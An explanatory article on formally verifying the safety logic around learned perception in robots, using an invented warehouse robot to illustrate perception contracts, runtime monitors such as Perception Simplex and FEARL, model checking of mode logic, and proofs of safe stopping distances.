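# Formal verification of the safety logic around learned perception in robots

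## The robot's control loop and what a proof about it can say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly done by computer, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Robots are harder to verify because many now depend on learned perception, in which a trained model, usually a neural network, turns sensor data into an estimate of the robot's situation. These robots often also have a small piece of safety logic, a set of hand-written rules with finitely many modes that permit, limit or override the robot's actions. Engineers can prove a lot about these rules, but the rules act on the network's output, so a proof about them applies to the real robot only if the network also meets certain conditions.

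A proof of this kind needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). A verification tool takes all three and reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in the violation. Engineers can write down all three inputs with some confidence for a chip or a device driver, but for a robot with a camera they can do so only for some parts.

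### The loop in four equations

The example in this section is an invented warehouse robot that shares its aisles with people. It has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so braking from full speed takes one second. Its camera takes a frame every 0.1 s. The reaction time, from when a person comes too close to when the brakes begin to act, is 0.2 s, including the wait for the next frame. People walk at 1.6 m/s, slightly faster than the robot can drive. A neural network, the detector, reduces each frame to one of three reports about the nearest person: clear, far or near. On a clear report, the safety logic selects RUN mode, which allows full speed; on far, it selects SLOW, which caps the speed; on near, it selects STOP, which applies the brakes.

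These parts form a closed loop. The camera photographs the aisle, the network turns the photograph into a report, the logic turns the report into a command, and the command changes how the robot moves. The next frame then shows the aisle from a new position, so every action affects what the camera records afterwards. As equations, with each quantity on the right taken at time t:

| Part | Equation | In the warehouse |
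|---|---|---|
| Motion | x(t+1) = f(x, u) | Robot and people move to their next positions |
| Sensor | y = g(x, v) | The camera turns the scene into an image |
| Perception | z = h(y) | The network turns the image into clear, far or near |
| Safety logic | u = c(z) | The rules turn the report into a command |

Here the physical state x consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it. The command is u, the image is y, the report is z, and v is everything else that affects the image, such as the lighting, dust on the lens or the colour of a jacket. Substitution gives the whole loop as x(t+1) = f(x, c(h(g(x, v)))). Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) write a lane-keeping vehicle in this form in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) survey the field with the same four parts in *Formal Verification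 Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, and remark that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistants already in use resemble this scheme.

The equations need some interpretation before they can be used in a proof. If the logic has a memory, such as how long ago the last near report arrived, that memory is included in x and is a second input to c. Commands that have been sent but have not yet reached the brakes are also included in x. People's movements can't be predicted exactly, so f has to return a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Hsieh and colleagues say this generalisation leaves their method largely unaffected.

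The treatment of v matters more. Hsieh and colleagues hold it fixed for a whole run, while Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, draw a new value at every step. If v is fixed, a jacket that hides a person from the detector in one frame may well hide the same person in the next twenty, whereas drawing new values makes long series of misses rare. The four lines are the same in both cases, but the resulting risk can be very different.

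### Why the perception network resists verification

A perception network such as h can have billions of parameters, which Mitra and colleagues regard as ruling out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. A deeper difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that no one can write down the right output for every image. LaneNet, the lane detector that Hsieh and colleagues studied, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or about 393,000 numbers per image. A specification of h would have to state, in terms of such numbers, which images contain a lane marking or a person. If an engineer could write that rule, there would be little need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects would be, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components,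 calls writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

As *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes, researchers have therefore mostly proved properties that require no description of a set of images, chiefly local robustness. A local robustness proof shows that shifting each pixel value in one photograph by up to a tiny amount cannot change the network's answer.

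*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual competition for such tools, describes a benchmark with two vision transformers, a modern type of image network, in which each value of a 32-by-32 colour photograph may shift by 1/255. The benchmark's proposers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, with roughly 70,000 parameters each. The networks label only about 60 and 62 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, so an answer that is proved stable may still be wrong. The competition also includes far bigger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But a robustness proof for a bigger network still covers only particular photographs and slight variations of them, which will not include the robot's camera images of a person in the warehouse.

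One way around the missing specification is to model the camera too. If a generative network g′ produces an image for each state x, then h(g′(x)) is an ordinary function from true distance to estimated distance, and a verifier can check the estimate against the true distance. *Generate and Verify* (2020) takes this approach with a learned decoder. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) propose a related approach that uses a simulator instead of the decoder.

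In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 regions, proved 6,536 of them safe and found an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 percent undecided. The images were grey and 32 by 32 pixels, and the computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. On a colour version, they have decided over 80 percent of the regions so far. They still call the vision-based case "largely open". The main limitation is that the guarantees hold for the generative stand-in, with no formal guarantee connecting it to a real camera, so the approach replaces an unproved assumption about the network with one about the model of the lens and the scene.

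The safety logic has none of these problems. For the warehouse robot, c has only three rules, its inputs and outputs are finite, and it is easy to state what it should do. The motion f is textbook mechanics with a limit on how fast people walk. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) makes the same observation about a cruise-control system, which apart from its learned estimator is a classical control system that can be analyzed with methods developed over decades. Real controllers and vehicles can be complicated enough to make those methods hard to apply, but that difficulty is familiar.

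### Terms for stating and proving safety

A *transition system* is a set of states, some marked as initial, with the steps that lead from one state to another and labels for the facts that hold in each state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the classical model on which formal methods work. The warehouse robot's safety logic is a small transition system with nine transitions, one for each combination of its three modes and three possible reports. The report "near" leads from any mode to STOP.

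A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, so any violation can be shown with a finite run. Engineers usually write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually", to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never enter an occupied conference room. For the warehouse robot, a first candidate is G(report = near → mode = STOP).

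*Model checking* is an automatic search through all behaviours of a finite model for one that violates the property. The search either finds a counterexample or establishes that none exists. For the candidate just given, it checks the nine transitions and finds that all three with the report "near" end in STOP. Simulation and testing can also find violations, sometimes faster, but they cannot show that none exist.

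A model contains *nondeterminism* when it allows several next states and attaches no probabilities to them. A proof has to hold for every one. For example, a person who is far in this frame may be clear, far or near in the next. This is a cautious way to model unpredictable behavior, but Seshia and colleagues warn that an environment model with too much freedom produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. If people in the model can appear anywhere at any time, then in some runs a person appears directly in front of the moving robot, and every design fails. Capping each person's speed at 1.6 m/s, or 0.16 m per frame, removes those runs.

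Adding probabilities to the model lets a checker compute how likely a violation is, as well as whether one can happen. In a *Markov chain*, the present state alone determines the probability of each next state. For example, a person who is far might be near in the next frame with probability 0.04. A *Markov decision process* adds choices, made by a controller or an adversary, that determine which probabilities apply. The probability in this example might be 0.04 in RUN and 0.02 in SLOW. Mitra and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing by camera, where a checker computes the probability that the aircraft eventually strays more than a set distance from the centre line. If the model leaves choices open, the checker can compute the worst case over all of them.

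These models replace the perception network with an abstraction, a simpler model that is *sound* if it includes every behaviour of the real component. Hsieh and colleagues define soundness for the camera and network together. Their abstraction M assigns to each true state a set of possible reports, and M is sound if the real report always lies in that set. Every run of the real system is then also a run of the abstract one, so any property that holds in all abstract runs also holds in the real system. An M that allows the reports clear, far and near in every state is sound for any detector but, as Hsieh and colleagues note of such all-permitting abstractions, useless for proving safety. A tighter M makes more properties provable, but someone has to show that it is still sound, and with a camera in the loop the evidence for that comes from data. Peper and colleagues therefore define a statistical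 version of soundness, in which the model built from a finite sample contains the real behaviour with a stated confidence.

### The report and the world

Two statements about the warehouse robot sound almost alike: "if a person is reported near, the robot stops" and "if a person is near, the robot stops". If "stops" means that the robot's safety logic selects STOP, then in temporal logic they are G(report = near → mode = STOP) and G(person near → mode = STOP).

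A model checker shows the difference between the sentence about the report and the sentence about the person. Suppose the person's true zone is clear, far or near, and the detector can report any of the three regardless of the truth, which is the all-permitting abstraction. There are nine combinations of true zone and report, and the report determines the robot's mode. The sentence about the report holds in all nine, but the sentence about the person has two counterexamples, each one frame long: a near person reported as clear, with the robot in RUN, and a near person reported as far, with the robot in SLOW.

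No improvement to the rules can fix this. The logic receives the same input, "clear", whether the aisle is empty or contains a person the detector missed, so it must respond the same way in both cases. To satisfy the sentence about the person for every possible detector, the logic would have to select STOP on every report, and the robot would never move.

We can repair it by assuming that the detector never reports a near person as clear or far. This removes the two bad combinations, and the property about the person holds in the remaining seven. Two of the seven are false alarms, in which the detector reports near but the nearest person is far away or absent. They delay the robot but don't violate the property. The assumption is a perception contract, a limit on perception errors under which the rest of the system is provably safe. This contract is far too strict for a real network, which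 will eventually miss someone.

It is also stricter than safety requires. During one frame the robot covers at most 0.15 m and a person 0.16 m, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 0.31 m, and a robot with that much margin can safely miss a single frame. Hsieh and colleagues expect this benefit from analysing the whole loop, since the physical world changes smoothly and an occasional misclassification need not matter. Seshia and colleagues likewise advise specifying the entire system rather than the learned component by itself. For example, a requirement that the vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object while moving is easy to state and does not refer to images.

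Such a requirement is a property of the world, but proving it still requires the assumption about perception. Miao and colleagues studied a cruise-control system that shows what can happen when this assumption fails. They started with a controller that keeps the car safe when perception is perfect. They then used real networks to estimate the lane position and the distance to the car ahead, and collected 45 simulated scenarios, across different roads and weather conditions, in which the system violated its safety requirement.

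## Where the safety logic sits and which sensors it trusts

The controller in that cruise-control study relied on learned estimates. Engineers can give the safety logic another source of information, such as a laser scanner that measures distance without a neural network. They can then prove different things depending on whether the logic uses the scanner, the network or both.

### One reading in three arrangements

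Suppose the warehouse robot also carries a laser scanner, or LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light. It scans as often as the camera takes frames. Its trip distance is 3 m, which leaves the robot room to stop before a person walking towards it arrives. A person in a grey jacket stands in the aisle 2.4 m ahead. The scanner measures 2.4 m, but the detector misses the jacket and reports clear.

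If the logic reads only the scanner and can override the learned part of the robot, it compares 2.4 m with 3 m and selects STOP, whatever the detector reports. An engineer can therefore prove this without assuming anything about the network. The proof does assume that the person reflects the beam, that some part of the body is at the height of the scan, and that the measured distance is right to within a known error. However, the scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the logic has to allow for any object being a person who might walk towards the robot. As a result, the robot also stops 3 m short of the pallet it came to collect, unless the designers add a slower mode for close approaches.

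If the logic reads only the detector's report, it receives "clear" and selects RUN. Without a perception contract, an engineer can prove only how the logic responds to each report. But using the detector's report lets the rules distinguish a person from a pallet, or refer to anything else a network can recognise.

The logic can also compare the scanner's objects with the learned detector's. If the scanner finds an object 2.4 m ahead, such as a person, and the detector reports no matching object, the logic brakes. If the detector also reports the person, the logic leaves control to the learned planner. This avoids many needless stops, since a pallet that both report doesn't trigger braking. But the proof is narrower, because it covers only braking for objects that the scanner finds and the detector misses. It doesn't cover a planner that drives badly despite having correct information about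 the person.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a general term for having a trusted monitor watch an untrusted component and switch to a trusted fallback. One of its origins is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In this design, a high-performance controller that no one can fully verify runs the system, and a simpler, more dependable one takes over when safety requires it. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement for functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

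In every cycle, the monitor takes the latest measurements and the learned part's proposed command. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) distinguishes two things it has to check: whether the estimate of the robot's situation is valid, and whether the command is safe given that estimate. In the paper's example, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s in a warehouse aisle needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 0.2 m margin. If something blocks the view and only 0.8 m of clearance is reliable, the monitor should refuse the command. A monitor using an outdated map that shows an empty aisle does the same arithmetic correctly but lets the robot drive on.

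The switch has to happen while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which some controller can keep the system inside the set. For a robot facing a fixed shelf, the set contains the combinations of speed and distance at which the robot can still brake in time. A supervisor rejects any command that would take the robot out of the set and replaces it with one from the controller that keeps the robot inside. Zhong also builds supervisors that provide a probabilistic guarantee by estimating the risk of a violation from the history of the run.

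The fallback needs its own guarantee. Braking suits a warehouse robot because the robot can remain stopped indefinitely, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes backup policies from fallback policies. A backup policy brings the system into a known set of safe states within a fixed time and then keeps it there. A fallback policy is only a candidate manoeuvre, and its predicted path has to be checked for a limited time ahead. The paper's safety filter simulates a library of such manoeuvres in parallel, selects one whose predicted path is safe, and changes the proposed command as little as the resulting constraint allows. With ordinary fallback policies, the guarantee lasts only as long as the simulated path, and an obstacle that comes into view can end it sooner. The guarantee also depends on a valid map of the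 free space, and the paper does not cover the certification of perception.

The safety logic eventually has to return control to the learned part. If the warehouse robot resumed as soon as the scanner read 3.01 m, a person shifting from foot to foot at that distance could make it brake and start again several times a second. Requiring a reading of at least 3.5 m for a full second before resuming would prevent this. Before control returns, the robot must also be in a state from which the fallback would work again, even if the learned part immediately proposes the worst possible command.

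### Perception Simplex: comparing a network with geometry

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues (2022) applied the simplex idea to perception in self-driving cars. They began with four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three, the car's system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier, and in the fourth it disregarded a pedestrian after changing how it classified her. They caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but they chose missed obstacles as the fault to guard against.

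The forerunner of this work, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), argues that avoiding every obstacle individually is the same as avoiding all the ground that obstacles occupy. To avoid a collision, the car therefore needs to know which ground is occupied and how far away it is, but not what is standing there. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only delays the car, but overestimating it invalidates the braking decision, so overestimates need a strict limit.

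A classical program called Depth Clustering can meet this reduced requirement. A car's LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, and on flat ground the points that neighbouring beams hit form a nearly level line. When a beam hits an upright surface, the line turns upwards. The program marks an obstacle where the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Because this rule is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could derive the lowest obstacle the program is certain to find at each distance.

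That result leads to a speed limit. A safety standard fixes the height of the obstacles that the car must detect, the geometry gives the distance at which it will detect them, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, Bansal and colleagues obtain 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The formula implies a D of about 21 m. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m, but the proof cannot guarantee that it will find so low an object much farther away than 21 m.

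The 0.01 s delay looks optimistic, because the longest delays in the same experiments were 38 ms for obstacle detection and 10 ms for fault handling. Using their sum, 48 ms, lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

At runtime, the logic compares the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds with the objects that the car's main perception system reports. If an obstacle matches none of those objects and the car could hit it before stopping, the logic applies the brakes.

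Bansal and colleagues tested the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main LiDAR to cover. The researchers excluded about 5,000 labels because the obstacles were too close to the car, where the design relies on additional short-range sensors. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected all 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into several pieces, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, though they had also designed the method they were judging. The 10 split detections came from one vehicle in consecutive frames, so the 7,565 cases are far from independent.

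In simulation, the car drove towards a stationary vehicle that had been deleted from the main system's output. The 2,400 runs included comparison runs without the deletion. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the deletion did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the ideal car.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a person walking towards the robot, which is the main hazard in the warehouse. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that group points and filter noise. Because the logic responds only to mismatches, it releases the brakes once the main system has detected the obstacle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the override ends once the main system reports the deer, even if the car then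 hits it. They defend this by arguing that swerving or braking might cause a worse collision with other traffic, which the simple logic cannot judge. A follow-up, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), applied the approach to aircraft that land vertically.

### FEARL: a small network that can be verified

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a more recent design called FEARL, for Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning. A large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A much smaller network, the safety module, receives this vector and readings from simple sensors, and chooses every action. In one version, the controller is a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that turns images and written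 instructions into robot actions) with about 256 million parameters. The safety module has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters.

The safety module is learned, and the hand-written rules are in the specification it must meet. For indoor navigation, the sensor input is 11 LiDAR distances across the front half-circle, and one rule forbids driving forward when the three central distances are between 0 and 0.2 m. The verifier checks such a rule for every possible context vector. In the regions that pass, the action is safe regardless of how the large controller interprets the image, even if it hallucinates.

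The verification tool, ε-ProVe, divides the possible inputs into regions and certifies those where it finds the module safe. It works from samples, so the certificate is statistical. Corsi and colleagues set it to allow violations in at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume, with 99.99 percent confidence. A runtime shield checks actions only when the input falls outside the certified regions, and replaces any that break a rule.

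| Task | Sensors for the safety rules | Certified share of inputs | Violation rate, without → with shield | Steps overridden | Success rate, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | Position | 99.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.09% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 LiDAR distances | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action controller | 11 LiDAR distances | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
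| Outdoor | Position and heading | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield removed all violations in these simulations. Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small, but the vision-language-action version lost almost 12 percentage points of success. It needed about nine times as many overrides as the custom indoor controller, even though its certified share was larger. The certified share counts all possible inputs equally, but a robot mostly encounters a few of them, so one that often encounters uncertified or wrongly certified inputs can do worse than the percentages suggest.

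Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor task on a real wheeled robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. The tool certified 77.1 percent of the inputs, at a lower confidence of 97.6 percent. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, while 27.8 percent of runs without it ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1 percent either way. When the tracking system gave the robot a false position, it lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because the rules used only the LiDAR. The shield clearly helped, but 18 runs are few. With a true collision rate of 15 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collisions in 18 runs.

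The rules apply at a distance of 0.2 m, which suits a room with fixed obstacles. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers twice that distance in one 0.25 s step of the simulated indoor robot. The warehouse robot would need a much larger distance.

### Rules about what things are

A household robot may need a rule such as "never hand a hot cup to a child". A laser scanner can't measure whether a cup is hot or whether the person reaching for it is a child, so each term in the rule is a learned predicate, a statement about the world that a trained model classifies as true or false.

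*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the existing checkers for rules of this kind. SafeGate, by Obi and colleagues, extracts safety constraints from an instruction to a robot and blocks dangerous commands with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Safety Chip, by Yang and colleagues, translates safety instructions into temporal logic and checks a language model's plans against the resulting formulas.

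With the cup rule in this form, a solver can prove that no approved plan gives a child a cup labelled hot, but a plan will still pass if the model labels a steaming cup as cold. The missed person in the warehouse was the same problem. A scanner could supply an independent measurement there, and an infrared thermometer could do so for the cup. Many predicates have no such instrument. For these, designers can make the rule cautious, for example by treating every cup as hot until there is strong evidence that it is cold, or by having the model report a set of possible labels. The robot will then also refuse more harmless requests.

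Huang and colleagues' own system, which protects people working beside an industrial robot, surrounds a learned person detector with extensive engineering that does not make the detector more reliable. At the design stage, a language model helps engineers turn the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 into a formula for the minimum distance between person and robot. This distance is the highest relative speed times the signal delay, plus 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. At runtime, ordinary code applies the formula to the output of the camera-based detector and selects a stop, a reduced speed or full speed. Two identical computer boards do this independently and monitor each other.

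In tests of 10,000 cycles, the slowest pass from image to decision took 57.66 ms, and a board detected a stalled neural processor in about 2 ms. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses a person, although people's safety depends on that rate. A second board running the same network won't lower the rate because, as Bansal and colleagues note, copies of a program share its faults.

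The system's more ambitious predicates, which cover unauthorised objects and dangerous behaviour, are weak so far. Huang and colleagues evaluated the models for these predicates by the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. The models averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and 0.45 on one of the object datasets. The tests ran on a workstation, and the models are not yet part of the real-time system.

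### What a range sensor misses

Huang and colleagues call traditional sensors "semantically blind" because they cannot distinguish a certified operator from an intruder. The argument from *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* answers this well for collisions, since a robot that stops for everything doesn't need to know what it has stopped for, although it loses time by stopping so often. The argument fails where stopping is the wrong response, as it may be with the deer, or where the harm isn't a collision, as with the hot cup. Corsi and colleagues accept the same limit for FEARL, whose rules cannot express that a glass cup should not stand near the edge of a table.

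Glass is a harder problem because it undermines the collision guarantee itself. Bansal and colleagues assume that every solid obstacle within range sends back a measurable pulse, except for transparent, highly reflective and highly absorbent surfaces. They concede that removing this limitation would require other kinds of sensor. In FEARL's real-robot tests, the software replaced a missing return with the maximum distance of 3 m. A glass door that returned no light would count as 3 m of free space, and the robot could drive into it even though the certificate still held for the 11 numbers.

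The opposite convention, treating a missing return as an obstacle, would immobilise a robot in a large open hall, where beams often hit nothing within range. In a room where every wall is within the scanner's range, every beam should return, so the logic can safely treat a missing return as a warning. Another remedy is an ultrasonic sensor, which can detect glass because glass reflects sound.

Whether a robot can detect an overhang depends on its type of scanner. Bansal and colleagues extended their proof to obstacles that begin above the ground, using a gap of 27 cm, the ground clearance of a saloon car. They could do this because a car's LiDAR sends out 32 or 64 beams at different angles. The Stretch robot's scanner measures in a single horizontal plane, as many scanners on indoor robots do. If such a scanner is mounted at shin height, its beam passes under a table top or a raised fork,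 and the scanner measures the distance to the wall behind. Scanners can also miss thin objects. FEARL's 11 directions are 18 degrees apart, so at 0.2 m a table leg 3 cm thick fits between two of them. Read literally, the rule against driving forward also requires all three central distances to be short, so a leg that only one beam hits would not trigger it.

Fog and dust shorten LiDAR range. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts it to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a LiDAR with a 100 m range would reach 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. Their formula then lowers the speed limit from 17.7 m/s to about 12 m/s in haze and under 4 m/s in dense fog. The guarantee still holds if the car can detect how bad the visibility is.

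These gaps are serious, but engineers can describe them in physical terms and look for them. They can walk through a warehouse with the scanner and mark the glass doors and the tables that its beam passes under. The site can then forbid overhanging loads, much as Bansal and colleagues rely on a road rule for the minimum height of obstacles. The rule has to hold every day, and a forklift parked with its forks raised would break it. No one can draw up a comparable list of the jackets, postures and lighting conditions in which the detector will miss a person.

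## Proving the safety logic, from its modes to the stopping distance

The safety logic has so few rules that engineers can check them completely, whichever sensor supplies the input. They can search every combination of modes and inputs to show that the logic selects STOP when it should. Whether the robot then stops in time depends on speeds, brakes and delays, so showing that it does requires a different kind of proof.

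### Searching all 27 combinations

The nine transitions in the earlier example left out a common failure, in which no report arrives because the detector crashes or a message gets lost. Suppose the warehouse robot's logic also has a watchdog, a counter that rises by one in each 0.1 s cycle without a report, up to a maximum of 2, and resets to 0 when a report arrives. The logic keeps the last report in memory. It selects STOP if the stored report is near or the counter is at 2. Otherwise it selects SLOW for far and RUN for clear.

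A state of this model consists of the mode, the stored report and the counter. Each has three possible values, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In each cycle, the detector reports clear, far or near, or no report arrives. The model allows all four events in every state, whatever is in front of the camera.

The robot starts in STOP, with near stored and the counter at 2. A model checker lists the combinations that the robot can reach after one cycle, then after two, and continues until a cycle adds nothing new:

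| Cycle | New combinations (mode, stored report, counter) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (STOP, near, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | (RUN, clear, 0), (SLOW, far, 0), (STOP, near, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (RUN, clear, 1), (SLOW, far, 1), (STOP, near, 1) | 7 |
| 3 | (STOP, clear, 2), (STOP, far, 2) | 9 |
| 4 | None | 9 |

The robot can reach only nine of the 27 combinations. Three of the nine contain a near report, and all three are in STOP, which proves G(report = near → mode = STOP). The three combinations with the counter at 2 are also in STOP, so the logic is always in STOP after two missing reports in a row. Ten of the other 18 combinations would violate one of these properties, for example RUN with near stored, but no sequence of events leads to them. Manganaris and colleagues call this kind of search reachability analysis, and mention that it can also prove that a program with parallel parts never gets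 stuck.

The property about missing reports is easy to forget. Without the watchdog, a detector that froze after a clear report would leave the robot in RUN indefinitely, yet the property about near reports would still hold because no near report would arrive.

The claim that the robot is in STOP whenever a person is actually near still fails, because the watchdog can detect when the detector stops reporting, but not when it reports that the area is clear while a person is near.

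The claim can also fail without any mistake by the detector. Suppose a person is far away, the detector correctly reports far, and the robot is in SLOW. The next report gets lost while the person steps into the near zone. The counter is now at 1, and the robot is still in SLOW. The robot therefore can't stop at the exact moment a person becomes near, so the near zone has to be large enough to allow for the delay.

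### From modes to metres

To find how large the gap must be, suppose the person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot, moving at 1.5 m/s, covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m during its 0.2 s reaction time and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking at 1.5 m/s², or 1.05 m in all. Braking takes 1 s, so the person covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m before the robot stops. The robot therefore has to start reacting while the gap is still at least 2.97 m. The scanner's trip distance of 3 m in the earlier example leaves only 3 cm to spare.

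| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person travels | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.85 m | 1.04 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.53 m | 1.39 m | 1.92 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.05 m | 1.92 m | 2.97 m |

The person's possible movement accounts for most of the required separation at every speed. At full speed, the same robot would need only 1.05 m for a shelf, but it must add another 1.92 m if it can't tell whether an object can walk. The table also shows that if SLOW mode caps the speed at 0.5 m/s, the robot needs about a third of the separation it needs in RUN.

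These figures apply to one robot with one set of brakes. They assume that the robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes, and that nothing worse can happen along the way. There are infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, so they can't all be checked individually the way the 27 states were.

### One proof for every speed

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a distance rule of this kind for all speeds at once. They used differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. An engineer describes the system as a hybrid program, which contains ordinary instructions and tests, choices that the program leaves open, and differential equations for the motion. The formula [program] P means that P holds after every possible run of the program. A safety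 claim then has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". In words, if the robot starts in an allowed state, then it is safe after any number of control decisions, each with a stretch of motion after it.

In the model by Mitsch and colleagues, the obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to a limit V. The robot can always brake, and once stopped it can stay where it is. It can also accelerate and choose a new curve, but only if the distance to the obstacle passes this test:

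distance > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time until its next decision can take effect. At its top speed the warehouse robot can't accelerate, so A is 0, and the formula gives 0.75 + 1.60 + 0.62 = 2.97 m, as before. At a lower speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.04 m if it doesn't accelerate but 1.35 m if it accelerates at 1 m/s², since it may gain speed for 0.2 s before it can react.

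The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that, while the robot moves, the distance exceeds v²/(2b) + V·v/b, the room the robot needs if it brakes immediately. The prover must show that a robot at rest satisfies this condition, that each control choice and the motion that follows preserve it, and that the condition rules out a collision while the robot is moving.

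For motion in a straight line, the braking case is short enough to prove by hand. The gap closes at a rate of at most v + V. Braking lowers the speed by b every second, so the term v²/(2b) falls at the rate v and the term V·v/b falls at the rate V. The required distance therefore shrinks at the rate v + V, which is at least as fast as the gap closes. A robot that had enough room when it began to brake still has enough at every later moment. The proof doesn't depend on a particular speed or distance, and it doesn't require solving the equations of motion because it only compares rates of change.

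If the robot keeps going at a constant speed instead, the gap can shrink by ε·(v + V) before the next decision takes effect. The test adds this amount in advance to the gap that the invariant requires. For the warehouse robot, it adds 0.62 m to the required 2.35 m.

The full proof is harder because the robot accelerates and drives along curves on a plane. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along whichever of two fixed axes gives the larger value. A person 3 m away on the diagonal then counts as only 2.12 m away, so the robot brakes earlier than it has to. The theorem prover KeYmaera carried out 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, but the researchers had to supply the invariants themselves. Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that some human help of this kind is unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide every formula of this form.

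### What the proof promises, and which errors it tolerates

The 2.97 m distance guarantees only what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, which means that the robot will have stopped before anyone touches it. A person can still walk into the stationary robot, and a forklift driver who comes round a corner and finds it in the way may be unable to avoid it.

For such cases they proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop. The extra distance is V²/(2b₀) + τ·V, where b₀ is the other party's braking ability and τ their reaction time. If a walking person reacts in 0.5 s and slows down at 2 m/s², this adds 1.44 m, for a total of 4.41 m. The proof then relies on assumptions about the person's reaction time and braking as well as about the robot.
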